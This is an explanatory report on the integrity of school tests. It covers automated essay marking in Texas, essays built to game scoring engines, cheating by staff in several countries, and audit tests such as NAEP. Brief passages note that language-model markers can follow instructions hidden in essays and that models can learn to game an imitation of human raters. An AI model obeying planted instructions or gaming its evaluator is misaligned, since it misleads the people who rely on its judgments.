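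Five districts sued to stop the state from publishing its 2024 ratings, partly because they distrusted the engine. Another 28 joined the following month, but the districts lost. Testing experts had defended the engine, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who sits on a committee that advises Texas on its tests. The districts offered only school administrators who found some results hard to explain. The judges added that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". The ruling established only that the districts had not produced the kind of evidence the law requires, not that the engine marks accurately.

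### Writing for the engine

In 2014 Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a long essay of grammatical-sounding nonsense. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that BABEL's essays got high marks from all four essay-scoring engines the team could try, including e-rater, which belongs to the testing company ETS. The team submitted 38 essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, an admission test for postgraduate study, and 16 received the top mark of 6. Of these, 14 were close to the site's 1,000-word limit.

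The engine used length and unusual words as signs of quality because good essays tend to have both. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by how many books they own, when anyone can buy books by the metre. ETS later updated e-rater to flag BABEL essays, but Perelman points out that the new version still gave many of them middling or high marks.

Perelman admits that no pupil could use BABEL in an exam room. The experiment did not include Texas's engine, which also measures features related to meaning. An ETS study in the same year found only a modest gain from replacing 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones. Palermo argues that gaming is a minor threat because anyone able to write a complex but empty essay must already be a sophisticated writer.

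That argument fails if somebody else writes the essay. People who take English tests for a visa, a job or a university place can find essay templates online, with fluent sentences and gaps for a few words about the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how people with weak English memorised such templates for the Pearson Test of English. The researchers, who worked for the company that runs the test, built a detector that looks for passages matching known templates. In a trial on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the others.

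Each new version of the detector caught more templates at first, but the rate fell over the following months as websites and influencers recommended different ones. Human markers also missed templates. They often gave a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they saw it, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same words several times.

Still, the contest had one good effect. People giving advice online increasingly said that a template alone would not earn a high mark, and that test-takers needed to address the question in correct English. When writing well is the easiest way to get a high mark from an engine, preparing for the engine is much the same as learning to write.

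In Texas, there is some evidence of teachers adapting to the engine, though not of cheating. Sarah Walker, who teaches tenth-grade English in Austin, has pupils write by hand to keep chatbots out of their work. But Walker recalled probably using AI to mark one of their practice STAAR essays, explaining to The Austin Chronicle that "this is who's going to be your evaluator". The pupils may well have learned something from the feedback, but it also taught them to write for a machine, and possibly the wrong one, since a general AI program and the state's engine can reward different things.

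Practice software could take this much further than a teacher with one set of essays. It could write thousands of versions of an essay, mark them with an imitation of the state's engine, and teach pupils whatever raised the mark. The early gains might reflect better writing and the later ones only superficial features, as with language models trained to score well with an imitation of human raters.

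A state could replace its engine with a language model, which would probably recognise BABEL's essays as nonsense. But a confident, polished style can sway language models, and they sometimes follow instructions that a writer has put in the essay. High agreement on ordinary essays would not rule out either problem, so a state should also test any new marker on essays by people trying to fool it.

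### More writing on the test

The best argument for marking by software is that it could make tests less narrow. Palermo points out that states have long relied on multiple-choice questions because marking essays by hand takes so much time and money. A pupil can answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating bad options, but has to produce an explanation or an argument when writing an essay. If schools teach to the test, it is better for the test to require writing.

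The Texas case partly supports this argument. According to The Austin Chronicle, the redesigned tests have six to seven times as many written answers as before, and every reading test now includes an essay. The education commissioner testified that the state could not mark all the answers without software or more money. Without the software, legislators might well have chosen to have fewer essays rather than pay for more markers.

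However, the new questions vary in how demanding they are. One of the three written answers on each reading test only requires pupils to rewrite a sentence or two clearly and correctly. The National Council of Teachers of English had warned of something like this in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), which said that engines get worse as answers get longer and that this would push test designers towards shorter tasks. It also objected that an engine needs a very specific question, which discourages more inventive ones. Newer software may cope better with length, but an engine still has to be trained on each question.

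Kentucky in the 1990s showed that schools can coach pupils for essays as well as for multiple choice. Marking by software could help if the state spent the money it saved on setting many kinds of writing task and changing them every year. If it set the same kind of essay each time, schools and pupils could learn both the format and the features that earn high marks from the software.

### Samples, appeals and published errors

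Texas already has the most important safeguard, a random sample of answers that humans mark without seeing the engine's mark. It could improve the sample by including some of the automatic zeros. It could also give one marker a batch of essays from the same school, because people recognise memorised text more easily when they see it repeatedly. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the danger grows over time because "people stop checking".

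Appeals help pupils who received the wrong mark, but the present system favours districts that can afford to risk the $50 fee for each unsuccessful request. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and about 65 percent came back unchanged, so the fees would come to about $176,000. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 submitted tests gained points and seven pupils went from failing to passing. The principal, Ben Jones, said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would probably not have risked the money themselves.

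Paid appeals can also distort the ratings. Suppose two schools each have 100 pupils one point below a cut score, and a second reading would give a fifth of them a pass. The school that pays for 100 reviews gains 20 passes for up to $4,000 in fees, while the other gains none, even though their pupils write equally well. A successful request counts towards a school's rating only if the school makes it within a set period, according to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional support centres.

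Texas has begun to fix this. Since December 2025, the state has automatically had humans re-mark the essay of any pupil one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. House Bill 8, the law that replaces STAAR, requires automatic re-marking for certain reading and writing tests from 2027–28. This is much fairer because schools no longer have to apply or pay for re-marking in the cases that matter most to their ratings.

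If re-marking can only raise a mark, re-marking near misses will push pass rates up slightly even when pupils have learned nothing more, because nobody re-marks the essays of pupils who only just passed. The state should report how many pupils crossed a cut score this way, so that people do not mistake the increase for better teaching.

The state should also publish detailed error rates every year, as it did for spring 2024. The most useful figures would show how often the engine differs from human markers on each question, in each grade and for each group of pupils. For appeals, the state could report how many engine marks and how many human marks schools challenged, and how many of each it raised. These appeal figures would replace the guesswork about the 58 percent.

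When the court ruled in 2025, Texas law did not specify whether people or machines should mark the tests. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, classes software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage the software's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it and overrule its results. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, which would let schools use marking software for over a year longer before suppliers had to comply.

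## Cheating by adults, and the monitors and markers that reduced it

In Texas, software or markers outside the school score pupils' essays. Many other school systems have let teachers supervise, collect or mark tests at their own schools, and some of those teachers have falsified the results.

Different methods of cheating leave different traces. If staff correct answer sheets after the test, a scanner can count the erasures. Jacob and Levitt report in *Rotten Apples* that in 1996 the company that marked the tests at Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, found up to five times as many erasures there as at other schools in the district. Of those erasures, 89 percent had changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the pupils scored significantly lower on a retest. Staff who give out answers during the test leave no erasures, but groups of pupils may then give identical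 answers to the same hard questions. Generous marking produces unusually many scores at the pass mark and unusually few just below it.

### Altered answers in Chicago

The economists Jacob and Levitt studied test data from Chicago's elementary schools for 1993 to 2000. They had no erasure counts, but they had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. They searched for classes that had both an unusual rise and fall in scores and unusual patterns of answers.

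Cheating raises this year's scores but teaches nothing, so the pupils should do badly the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 (the smallest in the city) to 1 (the largest), ranked the same pupils' gain a year later, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class whose gain ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If a good teacher produces the same first gain and the pupils then make average progress, the class gets 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

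They checked the answers for blocks of identical responses to consecutive questions, unusual similarity across the whole test, similarity concentrated in a few questions, and pupils who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong. Matching answers are suspicious when fifteen weak pupils all get the last five questions right and those are the hardest, but not when ten strong pupils all get the first five right.

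Strange answer patterns and wild swings in scores can each arise by chance. In ordinary classes the two were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with wild swings rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt took the excess over the ordinary pattern as their estimate of cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 classes have very strange answers, and the pattern elsewhere implies that 60 of them should also have wild swings. If 200 do, staff probably cheated in about 140, though nobody can tell which. Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's classrooms each year.

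The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed many cases. When the researchers altered real answer sheets, changing six answers to correct ones for half of a class, it caught fewer than 60 percent of the cases. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught 4 percent. But it wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated classes in which pupils had really learned enough to get six more questions right.

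In spring 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classes, a few weeks after the official test and under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The reading results, in points on the test's own scale, were:

| Classes | Gain from 2001 to the official 2002 test | Gain from 2001 to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
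| Large gains but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the suspected classes lost more than half of their gain, while the classes with large gains and normal answers kept all of theirs. The results therefore cleared good teachers as well as exposing bad ones, and the district used them to begin disciplinary action against some staff.

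Cheating also rose with pressure. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it began holding back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. In classes well below the city average, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 percent. Classes well above average, which were at little risk from these policies, showed no significant change. Third-grade teachers, who could test their own pupils while other teachers had to swap classes, were about 50 percent more likely to cheat, though something else about third grade may explain part of the difference.

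### Atlanta's convictions and its gains on NAEP

In 2015 a jury convicted 11 Atlanta educators over a conspiracy to alter pupils' answers on state tests. The scores had brought them bonuses and national acclaim. Many commentators treated the case as a perfect example of Campbell's law, but Aldeman, in *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, pointed out that the city had also improved on the federal NAEP tests, where its staff had little to gain and little chance to cheat. Under Beverly Hall, the superintendent at the time of the cheating, Atlanta had the largest gain in eighth-grade mathematics among the places Aldeman compared and tied for the largest in eighth-grade reading.

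Altered answer sheets on the state test cannot explain a rise in Atlanta's NAEP scores. The same pressure may have led some teachers to teach better, some to cheat, and some to do both. But NAEP tests different children each time, so changes in which families lived in Atlanta could account for part of the gain. A city average also doesn't show how the children whose answers staff had changed were doing. A child with a false pass may miss out on extra help even while the city's average improves.

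### Kind marking in New York

In the 2000s, New York's high school pupils had to pass five Regents Examinations to graduate, and teachers at their own schools marked the papers. The usual pass mark was 65. According to Andrews (2016), pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated how many papers teachers had moved over the pass mark. They drew a smooth curve through the scores well above and below the mark and used it to predict how many there should be close to it. If, for example, the curve predicts 5,000 papers just below the mark and the records contain 2,800, teachers have moved 2,200, or 44 percent, over it. Teachers in New York City moved that same percentage from 2004 to 2010, which amounted to about 6 percent of all papers in the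 core subjects.

In English, one extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, which could turn a failing 63 into a passing 67. State rules required schools to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored from 60 to 64, but not if they had only just passed.

After newspapers published the pattern in early 2011, the state banned this re-marking. The city then tried central marking by teachers from other schools, and about half of its high schools took part in June 2012. The table shows the share of papers just below the cutoff that markers raised over it.

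| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |

The 0.4 percent is not statistically different from zero. By June 2013 all the city's schools used central marking, and the bunching had disappeared. The ban removed most of it, but the 2012 comparison shows that central marking removed the rest.

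School ratings seem to have had nothing to do with teachers raising scores that fell just short of passing. Teachers raised 60 percent of these scores in 2001 and 2002, before federal or city accountability systems used the exams, compared with 42 percent from 2008 to 2010. Schools that the city graded D or F did this about as often as schools graded A or B. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for better results, the rate was slightly lower in the schools that could earn them. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Removing school ratings would therefore not have made the scores accurate.

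Raising failing scores to a pass had mixed effects on pupils. Dee and colleagues compared how outcomes changed after the reforms for pupils near the pass mark and for pupils safely above it. They estimate that raising a pupil's score to a pass increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Some pupils apparently moved on without learning introductory material that failing would have made them revisit. Honest marking therefore hurt pupils at risk of dropping out but helped some stronger pupils.

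England had a similar rule for its tests at the end of primary school, although an outside agency marked them. Until 2007, markers rechecked every paper up to three points below a threshold, but not papers just above it. IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement* reports that in the 2007 language test, the share of pupils above the highest threshold was about three percentage points larger than a smooth curve would predict. In 2008, after the government ended the practice, the excess was less than one percentage point. Outside markers can inflate results too, and Texas's automatic re-marking of near misses carries the same risk.

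### Outside examiners in Italy

Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2012), in *When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, studied Italy's 2010 national tests in Italian and mathematics, which all second- and fifth-graders took. The testing agency randomly chose schools, then one or two classes in each, and sent an outside examiner to watch the test and copy the pupils' answers onto the official sheets. In all other classes, a teacher from the same school supervised and the class's own teacher helped copy the answers.

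Pupils with an outside examiner gave 3.6 to 5.4 percentage points fewer correct answers than pupils in schools with no examiner. Scores were also about one point lower in the unmonitored classes of the visited schools, perhaps because staff feared that the examiner would look in. Distraction by the examiner could explain lower scores only in the monitored classes.

Nobody's pay or school career depended on these tests, though schools worried about their reputation. Some of the false answers may have come from laziness rather than ambition. Dee and colleagues cite research that attributes manipulation in southern Italy to teachers trying to save effort when they copied out the answers.

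Examiners had a larger effect in the south, where official results had been misleading. IZA World of Labor notes that southern primary schools outscored northern ones on the national test, although other evidence put the south well behind. An official who believed the national figures might have sent money to the wrong region. Monitoring a random sample of classes is enough to correct such regional comparisons, and requires one examiner per monitored class on test day. It does not correct scores at unmonitored schools or, by itself, improve children's learning.

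### Cameras in Romania

Romania's school-leaving exam, the Baccalaureate, decides who can go to university. Before 2011, pupils commonly pooled money to bribe the people supervising it, and richer families could also pay examiners privately for a higher mark. After a scandal in 2010, the government threatened teachers with dismissal and prison, and barred pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. It also recommended cameras in exam centres. In 2011, 25 of the 42 counties installed them, and the rest said they lacked the money. Every county had to have them in 2012.

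The pass rate fell from 81 percent in 2009 to 48 percent in 2011, partly because some very easy components were removed in 2010. In *Fighting Corruption in Education*, Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut used the staggered installation of the cameras to separate their effect from that of the threats. They estimate that cameras lowered the pass rate by a further 9.5 percentage points and overall scores by 0.31 SD. Scores did not fall on the oral exam in Romanian, which covered the same material but no longer counted towards the result, so a general decline in learning is an unlikely explanation. This is still weaker evidence than the Italian experiment, because counties chose when to install cameras and those that waited were poorer.

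The cameras lowered the pass rate of poor pupils by 14 percentage points, compared with 8 for other pupils, and fewer poor pupils won places at an elite university. The researchers had expected better-off pupils to lose more, because bribes cost money. One possible reason is that the cameras stopped the cheap, collective cheating shared by everyone in the room, but could not record a private payment to an examiner. The gap also widened between poor and better-off pupils who had earned similar marks in middle school, so differences in earlier achievement do not explain it. If a government stops only the cheapest way to cheat, families who can afford other ways can keep an advantage.

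### Computer-based tests in Indonesia

Indonesia's exam at the end of junior secondary school determined most admissions to senior secondary schools, and local governments pressed schools for high scores because they brought prestige. The government had tried to stop copying by raising the number of versions of the paper in each room from two to 20, and teachers from other schools in the district supervised. Yet when the education ministry checked answer patterns in 2015, with methods like those used in Chicago, it flagged a third of all schools for suspected cheating.

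That year the ministry began to move the exam onto computers. A server drew each pupil's questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject, which made an answer key useless, and marked the answers automatically, so no teacher could alter them. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) compared schools that switched between 2017 and 2019 with schools that had not yet done so. Scores at the schools that switched fell by 6.3 points out of 100, or 0.5 SD, in the first year.

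The size of the fall in scores depended much more on whether the ministry had flagged the school for cheating than on whether it had a computer lab, which suggests that pupils' unfamiliarity with computers was not the main reason for the fall. The computer tests also separated strong pupils from weak ones more clearly. In districts where many schools switched to computers, the schools still using paper also cheated less.

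Honest scores did not quickly lead to more learning. If schools had responded by teaching better, results should have recovered. An earlier version of the study, *From Cheating to Learning?*, reported a rebound within two years, but the published paper finds no improvement within three. The government abolished the exam in 2020, so there are no later results to examine.

The yearly cost of running the exam fell from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million, because nobody had to print and deliver the papers. These figures exclude the large initial spending on computers and servers. The changeover probably hurt some pupils. Most districts switched gradually, so a pupil who took the exam on a computer without cheating could be competing for a school place against pupils whose teachers had helped them on the paper version.

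### Audits and tablets in India

The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh tests more than six million pupils a year. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, gave some of the same questions to the same pupils under independent supervision and found that the official results showed about twice the true level of achievement. Within the same schools, the exaggeration was smaller in grades that had several versions of the test and outside marking. An earlier paper by Singh (2020), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, found the distortion especially severe for weak pupils, whom such tests should help schools to find.

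Singh then ran an experiment in more than 2,400 schools in another state, Andhra Pradesh. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Using tablet-based testing to reduce cheating in large-scale student assessments* (2020), fourth-graders in two-thirds of the schools took the test on tablets that education officials brought. In the other schools, teachers gave the test on paper. Scores on the paper tests greatly exaggerated what pupils knew, while scores on the tablet tests closely matched those on independent tests.

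The experiment introduced tablets and an outsider together, so it cannot show how much the technology contributed, and the outsider may have mattered more. The test covered one district and needed 3,500 tablets and 370 supervisors. The education department already had them, according to the Central Square Foundation, a nonprofit that supported the project. The experiment measured the accuracy of scores but did not examine whether accurate scores later improved teaching.

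### What AI adds to detection and evasion

Jacob and Levitt's method needs multiple-choice answers and the following year's scores, so it identifies suspect classes a year late. AI could extend the search to written work, for example by finding a class whose pupils all make the same unusual argument in different words, though some resemblance is innocent because classmates share a teacher. On a computer-based test, software can also check the time of each answer change, which is a better record than an erasure.

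AI could also help staff avoid detection. Jacob and Levitt's method caught nearly 60 percent of cases when they changed a block of six answers, but only 34 percent when they scattered the six changes at random among the questions. Their simulated good teacher mostly escaped suspicion because the pupils improved on the easiest questions they had been getting wrong. A dishonest school could use software to choose alterations that imitate this pattern, but it would have a much harder time with a supervised retest, in which the children have to produce the answers again.

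Pupils' own use of AI creates a different problem for supervisors. The studies in Italy, Romania, Indonesia and India all predate ChatGPT, so they show how well the remedies worked against copying, bribery and altered answer sheets, not against a chatbot on a hidden phone. Indonesia's thousands of test versions made a shared answer key useless, but a chatbot can answer a question that no other pupil has seen, so someone still has to supervise the exam room.

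Software can watch pupils through a camera and flag suspicious behaviour. If few pupils cheat, many of those flagged will be innocent, even if the program is accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pupils cheat, and the program catches 90 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It flags 90 cheats and 198 honest pupils, so more than two-thirds of those flagged are innocent. A flag therefore justifies having a person review the recording or giving the pupil a supervised retest, as in Chicago, but it does not justify punishment.

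Those reviews take staff time. *Efficiency, Usability, and Outcomes of Proctored Next-Level Exams for Proficiency Testing* describes an app that recorded sound, images and behaviour during a high-stakes exam in primary care. Candidates who used it got similar results to those on campus, but live monitoring and technical support still required a lot of human work. Candidates chose where to take the exam, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the app prevented cheating.

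If schools respond to AI-written homework by relying more on supervised tests, staff will have more to gain by falsifying the results. Replacing take-home essays with an exam makes cheating harder for pupils, but not for the school's own teachers if they supervise and mark it.

### Who controls the evidence

Successful checks took some part of the testing process away from the people who gained from the result. New York took away the marking, Italy the supervision and the transcribing of answers, and Indonesia the questions, the answer sheets and the marking. Cheating could continue at any stage those people still controlled. Romania's cameras did not stop private bribes to examiners. In New York, central marking would not have stopped a teacher from helping pupils during the exam, and the bunching test would probably have missed this help, because the teacher could not know then which pupils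 would end up a point short.

The outsider must also have no stake in the result. Teachers from other schools already supervised Indonesia's paper exams, but they worked in the same district, whose government wanted high scores as much as the schools did.

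## Independent tests, inspectors and regulators

Outside supervision of a test can show that pupils' answers are their own, but it does little to reveal score inflation, because pupils who have drilled for a predictable test do get the questions right. To find inflation, someone has to ask pupils different questions, or visit the school and see how it teaches. That person should be independent of the state as well as the school, since a state education department also looks good when scores rise.

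### Why NAEP is hard to game

Most studies of score inflation in American schools have used NAEP as the outside check. For each state, subject and grade, NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools, according to *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). Each pupil answers a small part of a large pool of questions, and statisticians combine the answers to estimate how the state's pupils would have done on the whole pool. If the pool has 150 questions and each pupil gets 30, a teacher who found out what one pupil was asked would know a fifth of the pool, and the pupil at the next desk would have a different set of questions.

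Schools also have little to gain from preparing for NAEP. It reports results for the country, the states and about two dozen large city districts, but not for schools or pupils, so a teacher whose class is in the sample never sees the class's score. State and city leaders care about the results, but nobody closes a school or pays a bonus because of them.

Leaving pupils out is probably the easiest way to distort NAEP results. States used to differ in how many pupils with disabilities or limited English they excluded, and a state that excluded more could look better than it was. To allow for this, Reardon and colleagues used adjusted figures that include the excluded pupils.

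### State tests and NAEP since 2009

*Two Watches* compares changes on NAEP with changes on the states' own tests between 2009 and 2024. It covers fourth- and eighth-grade reading and mathematics in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. NAEP normally runs every two years, so the researchers measured changes on both tests over the same two-year periods. They dropped any period in which a state had changed its test or cut scores, or for which the published data were inadequate, which left 750 of 1,428 possible comparisons. They also excluded the period from 2019 to 2022, which was longer and included the pandemic, leaving 628.

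In their model, each published change is the true change plus an error. For NAEP, the error comes mainly from testing a sample of pupils, and its likely size is known. The researchers could therefore estimate the average difference between the true changes on the two tests and how closely those changes were correlated across states.

| Two-year changes, without 2019–2022 | 2009–2024 | 2015–2024 |
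|---|---|---|
| Average change on state tests | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Average change on NAEP | +0.014 SD | −0.008 SD |
| Estimated gap | 0.045 SD | 0.049 SD |
| Reliability of NAEP changes | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Correlation between true changes on the two tests | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Since 2015, state tests have on average shown progress while NAEP has shown a slight decline. The gap of 0.05 SD is small, about half what earlier studies found for selected states in the 1990s and 2000s. But if it persisted for ten years on an unchanged test, it would reach 0.25 SD. The average pupil would then score at about the 60th percentile of the original pupils on the state test, even if NAEP scores had not changed.

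After 2015, only about 38 percent of the variation between states in NAEP score changes was real, and the rest came from sampling error. NAEP's typical error in measuring one state's two-year change was 0.046 SD, while the true changes typically differed from the average by only about 0.032 SD. Assuming that a state had changed by the average amount would therefore have been more accurate, on the whole, than relying on its own NAEP result. NAEP is a good check on a large gap that lasts for years, such as Kentucky's in the 1990s, but a poor guide to whether one state improved between one test and the next.

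Linking error makes the correlations less certain. To make scores comparable from year to year, test makers repeat some questions, and the results depend partly on which questions they happen to repeat. Testing every pupil doesn't reduce this error, and Reardon and colleagues found no estimates of it in states' technical reports. The correlations in the table were calculated as if there were none. If linking and similar errors are as large as the researchers consider plausible, the correlation since 2015 could be as high as 0.87, so the two kinds of test may agree much better than they seem to. These errors barely change the average gap.

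The researchers also combined state test and NAEP results. If scores on a state's own test rise by 0.20 SD, about 0.16 more than the average state's, then based on the figures since 2015, a little over a fifth of that excess would also show up on NAEP. The best estimate of the true NAEP change would therefore be a gain of about 0.03 SD. These estimates had a typical error of 0.025 SD using state results alone and 0.022 SD using both tests, about half the error of NAEP by itself.

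This could help in years without NAEP, but using it as an audit would be risky. The calculation assumes that a state's scores relate to NAEP scores in the same way other states' scores have in the past. If a state's scores were unusually inflated, its estimated NAEP gain would rise too.

### Why the gap is not all inflation

Scores on a state test can rise faster than NAEP scores because pupils have learned more of what the state asked schools to teach. If a state adds a unit on probability and NAEP has few questions on it, the extra learning will show up mainly on the state test. State English tests may also include writing, which NAEP's reading test does not cover. This may be why the two tests agree less well in reading than in mathematics. Reardon and colleagues describe the gap without trying to estimate how much of it comes from better-aligned teaching, coaching, cheating or the selection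 of pupils.

A small average gap can also hide serious inflation in some schools or districts. A state's results could match NAEP overall even if a tenth of its schools coached heavily, and NAEP could not identify those schools. Most Texas districts get no NAEP results of their own. Houston does, but only in two grades and usually every two years.

### Audit questions inside the official test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposed auditing scores by including a few unfamiliar questions in the official test. Separate audit tests are often unavailable, and critics can object that they cover the wrong material. They may also exclude different pupils than the official test does, and pupils may not try hard if nothing depends on the result. Putting the audit questions in the official test would avoid most of these problems, because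 pupils would answer them on the same day and with the same motivation as the rest of the test.

The proposal rests on comparing two weights for each thing a pupil might know or be able to do. One is how much the total score rises when the pupil gets better at it, and the other is how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Schools can inflate scores wherever the two weights differ. For example, recognising the 3:4:5 triangle may raise the score a lot but matter very little to that conclusion, while a topic that never appears on the test has no effect on the score, however important it is.

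Audit questions can cover important material that the test usually omits, or familiar material in an unfamiliar form, such as a Pythagoras question whose answer isn't a whole number. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of Graduate Record Examination questions, which found that near-copies of other questions were generally easier than questions with the same mathematics but a different style.

A low score on the audit questions may only mean that those questions are harder, so it doesn't show inflation by itself. Suppose pupils in schools under little pressure get 60 percent of the usual questions right and 50 percent of the audit questions, while pupils in another school get 65 and 45 percent. The 10-point gap in the low-pressure schools probably reflects difficulty. The other school's gap is 20 points, and the extra 10 points are a sign of possible inflation.

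### Three trials in New York

New York let researchers try this after its test scores had lost credibility. In the first three years of the state's testing programme, average eighth-grade mathematics scores rose nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores did over a four-year period that included those three years. State leaders publicly admitted that the results were misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

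*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes three trials on a state's mathematics tests in three grades. In the first, small random samples of pupils took a trial paper that did not count and included six audit questions. In the second, the researchers added up to four audit questions to each version of the official test. Before the third, the state itself had lengthened the tests and begun to cover standards it had never tested before, so the researchers used those new questions as the audit.

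They could not interpret the simple gap between scores on audit and ordinary questions, for the reason in the example above, so they checked whether the gap was larger among pupils whose teachers had more reason to coach them, especially those who had scored just below the proficiency cut score the year before. It was larger for these pupils in many of the trials, and it was also related to school poverty, but a number of trials showed no such differences.

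The null results are hard to interpret. The first two trials had few audit questions per pupil, and the first also had few pupils, who may not have been trying, so both could easily have missed real inflation. The third had many pupils and more audit questions, but the researchers did not choose those questions, which covered only previously untested standards. The method therefore looks promising for detecting inflation across a state, but these trials don't show that it could be used to judge a single school fairly.

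### Using AI to write audit questions

Koretz told Barker (2019), in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, that tests stay predictable partly because of cost. A language model that drafts questions cheaply would help most with audit questions, because each one starts to grow familiar after its first use.

The drafts would have to avoid the patterns in the old questions. A language model given last year's paper and asked for similar questions would only produce more near-copies. For the New York trials, the researchers arranged the old questions on each standard by year and looked for recurring patterns. A state could use AI to do the same, and then ask for questions that break those patterns. Subject specialists would still have to confirm that each question tested something pupils ought to know and was not merely unusual.

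Even with AI, states still need to try audit questions on pupils. A state has to know how hard a question is for children who haven't been coached, and a model's estimate would be a weak basis for accusing a school. But every trial shows the question to more people. New York could try its questions in another state with a different test, where teachers have had no reason to prepare pupils for the patterns in New York's test.

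A larger supply of audit questions could also make the results for individual schools more useful. In New York's second trial, every pupil in a school got the same version of the test. If 60 pupils each answer the same four audit questions, the school gets 240 answers, but they cover only four small parts of mathematics. If the state spreads 40 questions among the pupils, four each, the school still gets 240 answers, but to ten times as many questions. NAEP spreads its questions among pupils in much the same way.

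Schools could use the same AI models to prepare pupils for the audit. But if the questions were varied enough, pupils would have to practise applying what they knew to many unfamiliar kinds of question, and that preparation would be close to ordinary mathematics teaching.

### England's National Reference Test

England has run a separate audit test, the National Reference Test, in English and mathematics since 2017. A sample of pupils in more than 300 schools takes it a few months before their GCSEs. Each pupil takes one of several booklets in one subject. Neither pupils nor schools get results. The National Foundation for Educational Research, a research charity, runs the test for Ofqual, the exams regulator.

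Examiners set GCSE grade boundaries partly by using each year group's test results at 11, and they expect similar year groups to get similar grades. This stops grades from drifting upwards as teachers get used to an exam, but it can also hide real improvements in teaching between 11 and 16. Better results on the National Reference Test can reveal these improvements and give Ofqual evidence for allowing more high grades.

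American researchers mostly use NAEP to find exaggerated gains, while England needs its test mainly to find real gains that its grading method would otherwise hide. The English test reuses many of its questions, which makes it easier to compare years but means the questions must be kept secret. It can't be used to audit individual schools because each contributes only a few dozen pupils.

### Mississippi and the pupils held back

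A low-stakes audit test can become a target if politicians begin to compete over it. Mississippi's average fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose from 209 in 2013 to 219 in 2024, while the national average fell from 221 to 214. A 2013 state law paid for reading coaches and phonics training, and required schools to hold back third-graders who failed a reading test, with some exceptions. The gain made the state famous, and other states copied its approach.

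The statisticians Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2025 that holding pupils back had produced much of the gain, because it kept the weakest readers out of the fourth-grade sample. If a state that had never held anyone back began to hold back the weakest 8 percent of its third-graders, its fourth-grade average would at first rise by about 0.16 SD, or some six points on NAEP, without anyone reading better.

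But those children enter the sample when they reach fourth grade a year later, so from the second year on, each fourth grade includes the children held back from the year before. If the extra year raises their scores by 0.4 SD, the lasting effect on the state's average is 8 percent of that, about 0.03 SD or roughly one point. Mississippi also held back many young children before the law, so only the increase since then could have raised the average. Holding pupils back is therefore unlikely to explain most of a ten-point gain that has lasted for years.

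It is less clear how long the benefit lasts for the children. Mississippi's eighth-grade reading average was about 253 in both 2013 and 2024, while the national average fell by about nine points, so the state moved closer to the national average.

The dispute over Mississippi's NAEP scores is about whether its fourth graders were comparable from year to year. Nothing suggests that teachers coached pupils for the test. Sampling children by age instead of grade would avoid the comparability problem. NAEP has a separate long-term test that does this, but it gives only national results.

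### Cuts at the agency that runs NAEP

The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the U.S. Department of Education, runs NAEP. In February 2025 the department cancelled the long-term test for 17-year-olds and put the center's commissioner, Peggy Carr, on leave. Layoffs the next month cut the center's staff from about 100 to a handful. In April the board that sets NAEP policy dropped about a dozen tests planned for the years up to 2032, including the writing tests, to protect the main reading and mathematics tests.

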